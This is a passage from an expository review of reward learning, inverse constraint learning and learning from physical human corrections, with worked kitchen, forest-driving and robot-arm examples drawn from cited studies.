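Whether a leftover ambiguity is a problem depends on what the learner does with the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares the changes to a reward that would not affect the data with the changes that would be acceptable in a given application. If every change of the first kind is also of the second, the data are good enough. The expert's policy in the old kitchen is good enough for a robot that will stay there, since shaping preserves the optimal actions there, but not for one that must work around a new door. The comparison also gives a partial ordering of data sources, in which one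 source is at least as informative as another if it leaves no ambiguity that the other would remove.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) accept this approach but point out that the comparison is hard to check outside simple cases and gives only a yes or no, without measuring how bad the damage could be. They instead propose keeping every reward that fits the evidence and choosing the output whose worst possible error is smallest.

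In one example, an imaginary woman named Alice likes driving over some objects on a road more than others, and the learner has to estimate how strongly she prefers one driving policy to another. The true value is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback (one demonstration and five comparisons), the rewards consistent with that feedback give values from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. A learner that used an arbitrary one of these rewards could be off by about 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't yet establish which policy Alice prefers.

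This kind of caution is only as sensible as the list of candidate rewards. Suppose the robot in the new kitchen considers only the plain and the shaped rewards. If it takes the hall, it loses nothing if the plain reward is right and 7 if the shaped one is. If it passes the person, it loses 2 if the plain reward is right and nothing if the shaped one is. To keep its worst loss small, the robot should carry the knife past the person, because the shaped reward, though false, happens to contain larger numbers. Lazzati and Metelli limit every reward to between 0 and 1, which makes it harder for a candidate with large values to dominate in this way but doesn't correct a false candidate.

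Another way to identify the rewards is to fix some of them in advance. Econometricians choose an anchor action in each state and treat its reward as known, usually zero. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the researcher already knows. Kang shows that one anchor per state is enough to identify every other reward, given the expert's policy, the transitions and the discount factor. In the three-state kitchen, a learner given the true rewards for the hall, for walking on and for staying at the board could work out the −3 from the expert's 75%.

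Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", which is fair as a description of behavior in one kitchen. But the choice of anchor can affect predictions when the kitchen changes. If the learner sets all three anchors to zero, when two of them should be −1, it infers a reward of −1.1 for passing the person. That fits the old kitchen exactly, but with the new door the learner predicts that the expert will take the hall 75% of the time, when the real figure is 88%. The learner could not discover this error by watching the old kitchen, so a known anchor value gives it evidence that an assumed zero does not.

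Kang is also skeptical of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's, then tries to split the resulting score into reward and potential. The split recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes, the transitions link the states closely enough, and training reaches its exact optimum. Kang shows that dropping any of these conditions can bring the ambiguity back. The kitchen example violates the first condition because its reward depends on which way the robot leaves the drawer.

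*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent expert runs. A hundred times as many runs therefore cut the error to about a tenth. But this measure counts an error in a combination of weights only to the extent that the expert's behavior is informative about that combination. If the behavior can't identify a combination, as with the bonus at the drawer, even a large error in it adds nothing to the measured error.

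### Goals and errors

All of this assumes that the expert pursues the reward, apart from some noise of a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The learner must infer both from behavior alone.

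An expert who always carries the knife through the hall may dislike passing people with a blade and plan well. She may instead love passing people with a blade, but plan so badly that she always does what she likes least. Or she may want nothing in particular and take the hall from habit. The noisily rational formula allows the second explanation, since β × reward stays the same if both change sign. Watching her in kitchens with different doors wouldn't rule it out, because always doing the worst thing by the reversed reward means always doing the best thing by the original one, whatever the kitchen.

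Armstrong and Mindermann's second argument is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the perverse story or the story about habit, and may even favor them. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to that length. The story about habit needs only a program for the behavior itself and a reward of zero. No explanation can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward has to reproduce the behavior. A realistic account of the expert, with her actual goals and biases, contains information that the behavior does not, so it is probably longer.

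The same doubt applies to a correction. One owner may stop the robot because she thinks it shouldn't carry knives past people, and another because she flinches at the sight of a blade and wishes she didn't. Both stop it on the same occasions, but the robot should adopt a rule from the first and perhaps ignore the second.

The shortest program that reproduces the expert's behavior probably computes it from something like a goal, because a program that listed the behavior situation by situation would be enormous. One could reply, then, that preferring short programs would lead a learner to the goal. But total length doesn't determine which part of the program is the planner and which is the reward, because labeling the whole program as the planner and setting the reward to zero adds almost no length. The learner needs some other principle to find the goal inside the program.

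What people say they want is also behavior, so a sufficiently perverse planner can account for it as well as for their choices. The argument doesn't cover evidence about how the brain reaches a decision, because it concerns only what a person does. To use that evidence, though, a researcher would have to assume which brain processes count as wanting something and which as making a mistake.

The most practical reply is to accept the conclusion and make the assumptions it requires. People infer each other's goals every day, presumably because they assume that others mostly want ordinary things and make familiar kinds of mistakes. A learner can do the same, and the simulated learners in *Human irrationality* often did better when they knew what kind of error to expect. This is consistent with the argument, which rules out only learning about those errors from behavior alone. Inferring goals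 therefore depends partly on a prior, as does inferring powers of two in the number game.

### What three stops don't supply

The robot at the counter is a long way from the learner in these theorems.

| Result | What it requires | What three stops at the counter supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, the rewards that fit | The expert's action in every state, and all the transition probabilities | One rejected action in one situation |
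| Cao and colleagues, one expert | The exact probability of every action, the discount factor and λ | Three identical objections, too few to give a frequency |
| Rolland and colleagues, two experts | The same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two discount factors | One kitchen and one person |
| Kang, anchor actions | A known reward for one action in every state | No known rewards |
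| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, fast estimation | Many independent runs, and a reward built from listed features | Three near copies of one event |
| Lazzati and Metelli, worst-case choice | A set of candidates that contains the true reward | A very large set, if the features are right |

The first row is the most serious. A stop doesn't show what the owner would have done instead, and it also leaves the doubt about scope that a complete policy would remove.

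Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a setting much closer to correction. An agent performs a series of tasks for a person. Whenever it surprises her by acting worse than she would have, she demonstrates the right behavior, and the agent tries to keep the number of surprises low. The changing tasks serve the same purpose as the second kitchen. According to Cao and colleagues, this line of research can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant, if the environments are suitably chosen. An owner could get some of the same benefit by taking the knife from the robot and carrying it round by the hall herself, then doing so again after the builder's visit.

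She may, however, object to any trade-off that permits passing the person. A reward of −3 means that a large enough gain in reward elsewhere would justify the pass. If she meant that nothing would justify it, she had a hard constraint in mind, and the learner should look for a forbidden set instead of a number.

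## A constraint inferred from safe driving

A driver crosses a forest many times, on the way to different places, and never hits a tree. Her routes bend where a straight line would be shorter. If a learner knows that she wants short routes, it can infer from the bends that something was in the way. This is inverse constraint learning, in which the learner takes the reward as given and infers the constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists autonomous driving, robot control and sports analytics among its applications.

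The learner could instead add a penalty for hitting trees to the reward. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, object that it is then unclear whether the driver swerved to avoid the penalty or to improve her trip in some other way. The penalty is therefore hard to apply to trips with other goals, whereas a constraint against hitting trees holds on every trip.

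### Expected routes that no demonstration uses

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with the equivalent of a map that has no trees on it. They apply the noisily rational model to whole routes, so shorter routes are likelier. A constraint removes every route that enters the forbidden region, and the remaining routes share out the probability. If the removed routes had a total probability of *q*, each remaining route becomes 1/(1 − *q*) times as probable as before. When *n* independent demonstrations all stay out of the region, forbidding it multiplies their likelihood by

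*(1/(1 − q))ⁿ*.

Suppose 40% of routes cross a clearing under the unconstrained model, but none of three demonstrations enters it. Forbidding the clearing multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations by (1/0.6)³ = 4.63, while forbidding a thicket that only 2% of routes would cross multiplies it by 1.06. The learner therefore forbids whichever region the driver would be most likely to cross under the unconstrained model, among those the demonstrations avoid.

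A factor of 4.63 is not much evidence. A driver who was free to cross the clearing would still miss it on all three trips 22% of the time (0.6³). With ten trips, that chance falls to 0.6%.

Scobee and Sastry's candidates are single states, single actions and single features. Their algorithm forbids the best candidate, recalculates which routes to expect, and repeats until the next candidate improves the fit by less than a set threshold. At the threshold they chose, it forbids anything that no demonstration uses but more than about 9.5% of the currently expected routes would. In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Nobody heading for the goal would have moved that way even without the ban, so the absence of such moves was little evidence of it.

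They also tested the algorithm on other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, using a reward learned from walks across the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm marked enough of the obstacle as forbidden to make walking through the rest unlikely, but it also marked three empty squares. Every demonstration must be free of violations, because a single careless step into a forbidden square prevents the algorithm from identifying that square as a constraint.

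### Safe examples and violations

When the examples are violations, the size principle favors the smallest forbidden region that contains them all. If the examples are safe demonstrations instead, it favors the smallest permitted region that contains them, and therefore the largest forbidden region consistent with them.

The four kitchen rules show how large the difference can be. Suppose a teacher draws three examples at random from the permitted situations, and each time the robot is away from the counter and from people, with nothing sharp in its gripper. All four rules permit this. Of the eight situations, rules L and P each permit four, S permits six and E permits seven, so the likelihood of the three examples is 1/64 under L or P, 1/216 under S and 1/343 under E. The table compares the result with that of the three staged violations described earlier, again starting from equal priors.

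| Evidence | L (location) | P (people) | S (sharp) | E (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three violations, drawn from the forbidden situations | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.108 | 0.865 |
| Three safe examples, drawn from the permitted situations | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Both rows assume that the rule influenced which examples the learner saw. This is more plausible for the driving, where the driver chose her own routes with the trees in mind, than for the kitchen stops, where the robot determined the occasions for stopping.

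Stops, however, are easier to collect than steering corrections. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) only requires a person to end a run when it becomes unsafe. From these stops it builds a warning system that is guaranteed to flag a chosen fraction of the robot's future errors. This guarantee limits missed errors but not false alarms, so by itself it doesn't prevent the learner from inferring too broad a rule.

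### Forbidding everything the driver didn't do

The preference for large forbidden regions leads to an absurd rule if taken to its limit. A fifth kitchen rule could permit only the one situation in the three safe examples and forbid the other seven. Its likelihood would be 1, which is 64 times that of L or P. In the forest, the corresponding rule forbids every patch of ground without tire tracks. Scobee and Sastry point out that forbidding everything not demonstrated is always the best answer if any set of states and actions can be a constraint. They avoid it by considering simple constraints one at a time and stopping early, and they mention two alternatives, a list of plausible constraints or a penalty on size. All three are inductive biases, because the demonstrations give no evidence against the absurd rule.

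Chou and colleagues take a more cautious approach. If the driver's route is the best that the constraint allows, any better route must break the constraint somewhere. The learner samples these better routes and keeps only the maps that forbid at least one square on each of them and none on the demonstrated routes. A grid of 25 squares has about 34 million possible maps. Four demonstrations left 256 of them, and adding the better routes left 3. Those three differed only in two squares. At least one of the two had to be forbidden, but the learner could not tell which from any task.

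A learner can then forbid only what every map not yet ruled out forbids, which may be very little. Chou and colleagues prove that safe demonstrations can establish at most an outer layer of the forbidden region, as thick as the distance the vehicle covers in one time step. Any route through the middle of a thicket also crosses its edge, so the learner can't tell whether the middle is forbidden too. If the driver only cares about distance, the learner can't infer anything from a straight stretch of road about what lies beside it, because no shorter route exists.

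People also don't drive perfectly, so a route with a slightly lower cost than theirs may still be safe. Chou and colleagues used demonstrations of human driving in a simulator, around a box and between some trees. They treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's. The assumed probability that a route was unsafe fell steadily to zero as its cost rose from 90% to 100%. The learned map had the largest error of any in their experiments.

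### Many trips under one rule

Trips to other destinations can show that ground one trip never touched is safe. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, assume that an expert performs several tasks with different known rewards but a single shared constraint. For each task, their algorithm computes the best policy that respects its current guess at the constraint. It then revises the guess to maximize the total penalty on these policies relative to the expert's across all tasks, and repeats. If one trip avoids a square but another crosses it, forbidding that square would penalize the expert too.

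They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where the robot could walk through the walls but received a penalty for doing so. Given the expert's behavior on one task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then averaging the ten or taking the strictest also failed. With the data from all ten tasks together, the learner recovered the walls approximately.

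Kim and colleagues prove that this method can identify a constraint exactly, up to scale, given as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. No policy may be a mixture of the others, and all must be ones that would earn more without the constraint. For a forest of 100 squares with four moves in each, that means 400 experts. Kim and colleagues consider exact identification an unnecessarily strict goal, because a driver who never has a reason to enter some part of the forest doesn't need to know whether it is forbidden.

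The weaker guarantee covers new tasks drawn at random from the same source as the old ones. With enough tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are, on average, nearly as safe as the expert's and earn nearly as much reward. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but with the square of the trip's length. Because the guarantee covers only the average, a policy can still make a bad error on a rare task. The guarantee also doesn't apply if new tasks come from a different source.

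*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) doesn't require a known reward. It restricts the learner to mixtures of behaviors that the demonstrations have shown to be safe. As Kim and colleagues point out, such a learner can't generalize in any meaningful way, so it may do very badly on a new task. In effect, it accepts the absurd rule for the sake of safety, except that it also allows mixtures of the demonstrated behaviors.

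### The trees and the ground in front of them

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the forest as its example. It shows that even a perfect learner with enough trips recovers a larger set than the trees, namely the states from which a crash is inevitable.

A car moving at 10 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second every second, needs 10 meters to stop. If it is 6 meters from a tree, heading straight for it, and has no time to swerve, it hasn't hit the tree yet, but it will. A state includes the car's speed and heading as well as its position. Let the failure set *F* contain the states in which the car has already hit a tree. The backward reachable tube, *BRT(F)*, contains *F* and every state from which no steering or braking is guaranteed to keep the car out of *F* under the worst disturbance that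 wind or a slippery surface could cause.

The lemma is about a driver who wants to maximize some measure of performance *P*. It states that these two problems have the same solutions:

- maximize *P(π)* over policies *π* that never enter *F*
- maximize *P(π)* over policies *π* that never enter *BRT(F)*.

A policy that never hits a tree can never enter the tube, because from there it would be bound to hit one. A policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of *F*, which is part of the tube. Both problems therefore allow the same policies and have the same best ones. No amount of safe driving can show whether the driver had the trees or the whole tube in mind, so *F* cannot be identified from safe driving.

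The theorem goes further and says which of the two the learner ends up with. It assumes that the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, while never entering *F*. The learner first computes the policy that maximizes the same total with no constraint at all. It then trains an ideal classifier to separate the states that this policy visits from those that the expert visits. The classifier's score for a state *s* is

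*c(s) = log[ρ₀(s)/ρ_E(s)]*,

where *ρ₀* and *ρ_E* measure how often the unconstrained policy and the expert visit the state. The states with an infinite score are exactly *BRT(F)*.

The proof compares which states each policy visits. The bonus for variety makes the unconstrained policy visit every state sometimes, so *ρ₀* is positive everywhere. The expert never enters the tube, so *ρ_E* is zero there and the score is infinite. Outside the tube, the same bonus makes the expert visit every state sometimes, so *ρ_E* is positive and the score is finite.

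No real driver heading to one destination covers all the safe ground in a forest. Qadri and colleagues note that the result also holds if demonstrations of many tasks together cover that ground. Without such coverage, the learner again forbids any ground the driver happened to skip.

The proof also assumes that a crash is certain from anywhere in the tube, but the tube includes states from which only the worst disturbance would force a crash. On a calm day in a real forest, the driver might pass through such a state unharmed. The learner would then count that state as safe, and its constraint would depend on the weather during the demonstrations as well as on the car.

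### The same obstacle with two cars

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars, one agile and one clumsy, that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Each car's state was its position and heading. Its speed was 0.6 plus an adjustment, which ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 for the agile car and from −0.7 to 0.7 for the clumsy one. Each car's turning rate had the same limits as its speed adjustment. A disturbance of up to 0.6 in each direction pushed both cars.

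The two tubes differ because the cars can back away from the obstacle at different speeds. When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can back away at 0.9, faster than the disturbance pushes it forward. The clumsy car can back away at only 0.1, so a strong enough push carries it into the obstacle whatever it does.

For each car, Qadri and colleagues trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. They ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on these demonstrations and separately computed the true tubes with a numerical solver. The learned constraints resembled the tubes. The agile car's constraint was close to the obstacle, while the clumsy car's was visibly larger. The pattern was clear despite small errors, which the researchers attribute to thin coverage in parts of the state space.

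Earlier work often used agile systems, which may be why nobody had noticed the difference between the tube and the obstacle. When a vehicle can stop or turn almost instantly, the tube barely extends beyond the obstacle, so the learner seems to have inferred the obstacle itself.

### A vehicle that handles differently

Suppose the demonstrations come from a truck whose brakes are half as strong as the car's. At 10 meters per second the truck needs 20 meters to stop, so the learner forbids driving toward a tree at that speed from within 20 meters. If the car adopts this constraint, it has to start braking 10 meters earlier than necessary. It may also have to avoid a gap between two trees that it could easily drive through, because the truck could not have made the turn. In a dense forest, the car may have no permitted route.

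Applying the car's constraint to a truck does less harm than the reverse. A truck that plans its whole route in advance will brake in time, because it would have to enter the forbidden region before hitting the trunk. But a truck that checks only whether its current state is forbidden could be 15 meters from the trunk at full speed, which the car's constraint permits, and be unable to stop.

Qadri and colleagues claim that moving a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle to a clumsy one also makes the clumsy one too cautious. This seems wrong if the clumsy vehicle can do nothing that the moderately agile one can't. In that case, the clumsy vehicle must crash from any state where the moderately agile one must, so it loses nothing by avoiding those states, by the same reasoning as in the lemma.

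They propose to recover the trees by collecting demonstrations from vehicles that handle differently and forbidding only what all the learned constraints forbid. If one vehicle is better than the others in every respect, this selects that vehicle's constraint. The method would be more useful with one vehicle that brakes badly and another that turns badly, since each vehicle's constraint would permit some of what the other's forbids unnecessarily. They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on how the vehicle moves. Both ideas are untested.

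The tube is an advantage when the learner will control the same vehicle. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned constraint to train a safety filter, which overrides a controller's commands as little as possible to keep the system safe. The filter has to act before a crash becomes inevitable, so it needs the tube and not just the trees. In four simulated tasks, including a car and a quadrotor, the filter outperformed two alternatives and did about as well as one trained with the true safety labels. Yang and Sibai warn that if the expert departs from the assumed controller for reasons other than safety, the learner will treat the states the expert skipped as forbidden.

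The same problem can arise with corrections. A passenger who grabs the wheel 12 meters from a tree is intervening before anything has gone wrong, and how close she lets the car get depends on how well she thinks it can brake. If she stops a truck at 25 meters, a learner shouldn't conclude that she wants every vehicle to stay 25 meters away from trees.

### Better routes that the driver didn't take

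*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual formulation of constraint inference as three nested optimization problems. Methods like Kim and colleagues' need to try out policies, usually in a simulator, because a real vehicle would hit some trees in the process. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) proposes a method, Counterfactual KKT, that learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. It is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard set that the solution to a constrained problem must satisfy.

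Write the constraint as a function *c* that is positive for anything forbidden. Leaving out the terms for the vehicle's own motion, the conditions are

*∇r = λ∇c*, with *c ≤ 0*, *λ ≥ 0* and *λc = 0*.

If the driver could gain reward *r* by moving a little further left but doesn't, the left side isn't zero. Then *λ* must be positive and *c* must be zero, so she is at the edge of the forbidden region, and the region lies to her left. The method works as follows:

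1. It fits a model of how the vehicle moves to the expert's recorded steps.
2. It takes stretches of 24 expert steps and adds random changes to the actions, producing 64 variants of each stretch. The motion model predicts where each variant would lead.
3. It scores each variant by its reward plus the estimated value of the state where it ends, and keeps those that score higher than the expert's own actions from the same start.
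4. It trains a neural network for *c* to be positive, on average, along the variants it kept, while the expert's steps satisfy approximate versions of the conditions above.

The third step extends Chou and colleagues' idea about higher-scoring routes. Zhang and colleagues, who include Chou, prove that if the expert's route is the best permitted one, and the motion model and value estimates are exact, every variant that scores higher must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise the expert could have followed the variant and then continued in the best permitted way, and the resulting route would have been permitted and better than the expert's.

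In practice the model and the estimates are approximate, so Zhang and colleagues checked the variants against the true constraints in five simulated walking and running tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the variants contained a real violation. In one task, which forbade moving too far backward, none of the variants broke the constraint at the first step, but 83% did by the last. Training raises the average of *c* over the whole variant, so it also raises *c* for early states that were still permitted.

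Training on the variants alone led straight to the absurd rule. The table gives the share of test moves that each version permitted.

| Task and what it forbids | True constraint | Variants only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, moving forward too fast | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, turning certain joints too fast | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, bending the foot too far | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
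| Cheetah, going too far backward | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, moving forward too fast | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

The version trained only on variants ranked moves well from safe to unsafe, but it set the boundary so low that it permitted nothing. The KKT conditions, which use only the expert's own steps, mostly permitted too much. Combining the two came closer to the truth on average, but still permitted too little in all five tasks.

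The combined method did well against its main alternative, ICSDICE, which also learns from runs that may break the constraint. In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions as a share of their combined area. This averaged 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. In the walking and running tasks, policies trained with Counterfactual KKT's constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations, although they earned less reward in some tasks. Only the constraint was learned entirely from safe data, because the policies trained on runs that might contain violations, after the learned constraint had filtered them.

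All of this depends on knowing the reward. The KKT conditions use its slope, and the third step uses its value to decide which variants are improvements. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it, violations rose in all five tasks. In the backward-movement task they went from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps, compared with 83 for ICSDICE, which had the true reward. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well reduced violations in every task, to 51 in backward movement. But that training requires the true slope, which a learner wouldn't have if it didn't know the reward.

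A learner that assumes the wrong reward can infer a constraint that doesn't exist. Suppose the driver takes the long way round by the lake because she likes the view. A learner that assumes she wants the shortest route will notice that she never takes it and infer that it is forbidden. Each further trip along the lake will make the learner more confident in this constraint.

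## A robot arm corrected by hand

Moving a robot's arm by hand gives the robot more information than only stopping it, because the direction and strength of the push hint at what the person would have preferred. Suppose an arm is carrying a mug from a cabinet to a table, and a woman sitting at the table pushes the arm down. She probably wants mugs carried lower so that they don't break if they slip. But her push also brings the mug closer to her and perhaps tilts it, and the robot can't tell from the force alone which of these changes she intended.

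Robots have traditionally treated a person's push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common approach, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence about the reward.

### From a push to new weights

The reward in their method is a weighted sum of features, *θ · Φ(path)*, where *Φ* adds up each feature along the path and *θ* holds the weights. The robot knows the features but not the right weights. When the person pushes, it does the following:

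1. It deforms its planned path. The two ends stay fixed, the pushed point moves with the push, and the neighboring points move part of the way. The robot takes the result to be the path that the person wants.
2. It adds up the features along the planned path and along the deformed one.
3. It shifts the weights in proportion to the difference: *θ_new = θ_old + α [Φ(deformed) − Φ(planned)]*.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on with the task.

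The third step follows from applying the noisily rational model to whole paths. The robot's prior is a bell curve around its old weights, with variance α. After some approximation, the most probable new weights maximize *θ · [Φ(deformed) − Φ(planned)] − |θ − θ_old|²/2α*, and setting the slope to zero gives the update. A larger α therefore makes the same correction change the weights more.

Suppose the mug's path has five points, and the woman pushes the arm at the third. She moves it down by 20 cm but also pulls it 8 cm toward herself.

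| Point on the path | Change in height | Change in distance to the person |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Second | −10 cm | −4 cm |
| Third (pushed) | −20 cm | −8 cm |
| Fourth | −10 cm | −4 cm |
| Last | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Total | −40 cm | −16 cm |

If both weights start at 0, α is 1 and lengths are in meters, the new weights are −0.40 for height and −0.16 for distance. The robot will now carry the mug lower. It will also favor being closer to her, with 10 cm closer worth as much as 4 cm lower. If she only meant to change the height, the distance weight is a mistake, and she will have to correct the arm again by pushing it away.

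The robot could keep the deformed path, but it would learn nothing for the next task. A weight applies wherever its feature does, so a robot that someone has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to a second. The feature list therefore largely determines in advance how widely a correction applies. If the list contains "height above the table", the robot applies the correction to all tables, even if the woman was worried only about the glass one.

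Ten people tried the method on a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. In separate tasks, they had to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry it lower, or keep it away from a laptop. They pushed less hard and for less time than with impedance control, and the arm followed the path the experimenters had shown them more closely. On a seven-point scale for how well the robot understood them, they rated it 5.1 with the learning method and 1.7 with impedance control, though they found it no more predictable. But the robot had only one weight to learn in each task, so Bajcsy and colleagues had not yet tested whether it could tell which feature a person meant.

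### One feature at a time

In 2018 the team proposed that the robot should assume each push is meant to change a single feature. The robot finds the feature that the push changed most and updates only that feature's weight. After the push shown in the table, the weights would be −0.40 for height and 0 for distance. If the woman also cares about distance, she can correct it with another push.

In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues compare this one-feature rule with the original. In their simulations, a person who pushed with perfect aim taught both versions equally well. A less accurate person, who tended to pull the arm toward her own body, had to correct the original version at 5.24 time steps on average and the one-feature version at 3.56. The original version required extra pushes to undo what she had taught it by accident.

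The rule works only if the intended change is also the largest, which depends on how the designer scales the features. Losey and colleagues scale them to be equally sensitive. If one unit meant 2 meters of height and half a meter of distance, the push in the table would change height by −0.20 and distance by −0.32. The robot would then ignore the height and learn only to come closer.

Twelve people used both versions on a real arm. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features needed correcting, the one-feature version ended with weights closer to the intended ones. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature version did better on the angle, which had been right from the start, but worse on the height. Some pushes may have tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the robot would have ignored the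 change in height. In both tasks the one-feature version made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt that they had less to undo, but they didn't use significantly less force or push for significantly less time.

### A push that no known feature explains

Both versions assume that the person cares about something on the robot's list. Suppose the list contains only height, and the woman pushes the mug away from herself. The arm dips a little as it moves, so the robot learns to carry mugs lower.

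Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, noticed that such pushes are inefficient. If she had wanted the mug lower, she could have pushed it straight down with much less force. Their method finds the smallest push *u\** that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push *u*:

*β = k / [2(|u|² − |u\*|²)]*,

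where *k* is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. This is the β of the noisily rational model, estimated separately for each correction. The real method uses torques at the arm's joints, but forces in three directions are easier to follow. A push of 6 newtons sideways and 1 newton down has |*u*|² = 37, and 1 newton straight down would have lowered the mug just as much. That gives β = 3/(2 × 36) = 0.04. For a push of 6 newtons down and 1 sideways, β is 3/(2 × 1) = 1.5. The first push looks almost random to a robot that knows only about height, while the second looks deliberate.

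To find out what values of β to expect, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct particular features of an arm's motion. They then estimated β from the recordings, with and without the relevant feature on the robot's list. When the feature was missing, β was mostly close to zero, although the pushes had still changed the other features enough to mislead an ordinary learner. The robot uses these recordings to estimate the probability that a known feature explains a new push. It then multiplies the usual change in weights by a factor between 0 and 1 that increases with this probability.

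In a second experiment, also with 12 people, the cautious robot's path stayed closer to the intended one when the relevant feature was missing from the robot's list. When the feature was on the list, caution made no significant difference. The team developed the idea further in 2020. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes this version as weighting each correction by how well the robot's current hypothesis can explain it.

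The method can detect a missing feature only if the push is an inefficient way of changing the known ones. For example, a kitchen robot measures its distance to people but can't sense sharpness, and its owner pushes it away while it is holding a knife. The push is an efficient way to increase the distance, so β is high, and the robot learns to stay away from people whatever it is carrying (rule P). If she meant that it should stay away only when carrying something sharp (rule S), the robot can't tell from the push. It would need evidence from another situation, such as the owner pulling it closer when it brings her a mug.

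A robot that detects a missing feature still has to learn it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had the person teach the missing feature separately, and the robot added it to the reward. This took less data and generalized better than learning the whole reward with a neural network. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2024) learned a reward from all three kinds of input without assuming anything about the task in advance. Their method learned more accurately than earlier ones, particularly when the person's objective was new or unexpected. A learner without a fixed list of features can represent more rules, so more of them are consistent with a single push.

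### A place or an object

In the kitchen, L applies to a fixed place, the end of the counter, while P applies to people and moves with them. A similar ambiguity arises when someone guides a robot arm to a cup on a coaster. The person may have meant the cup, the coaster or that spot on the table.

LIRA, a method from 2020, keeps all such interpretations until they conflict. In *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection*, Franzese, Celemin and Kober have the robot record where the movement ended relative to each object it can see. Each object has a reference frame, a set of coordinates that moves with it. Their experiments compared objects with one another, but a designer could add the table as another frame to represent a fixed location.

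Suppose that during the demonstration the cup and coaster were both 40 cm from the left edge of the table. The next day the coaster is still there, but the cup is at 70 cm. The goal is at 40 cm if it is measured relative to the table or the coaster, and at 70 cm if it is measured relative to the cup. LIRA groups the goals that coincide, moves toward the largest group and waits. If the person pushes the arm to the right, the robot rules out both the table and the coaster. If she leaves it alone, the robot rules out the cup, but it can't tell whether the goal depends on the table or the coaster until somebody moves the coaster.

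The robot also uses prior knowledge to avoid unnecessary questions. If an object stays at a constant distance from the gripper throughout a movement, the robot infers that it is holding the object and that the previous movement was aimed at it. In the example, if the arm then carries the cup away during the demonstration, the robot favors the cup without asking.

Twelve engineering students taught an arm to stack six boxes in three fixed pairs. The comparison system chose at random among the frames that fit, and people had to give a new demonstration whenever it chose wrongly. It needed four demonstrations, and each new one took about two minutes. LIRA needed one demonstration, plus pushes of about a second each, and cut the teaching time by at least half. It never placed a box wrongly, because it asked the person first. Like several methods in the first section, LIRA treats silence as approval.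 That seems safer here than with the coffee robot in the hallway, since the arm pauses at the disputed spot and the person knows it is waiting for an answer.

### A correction as a cut

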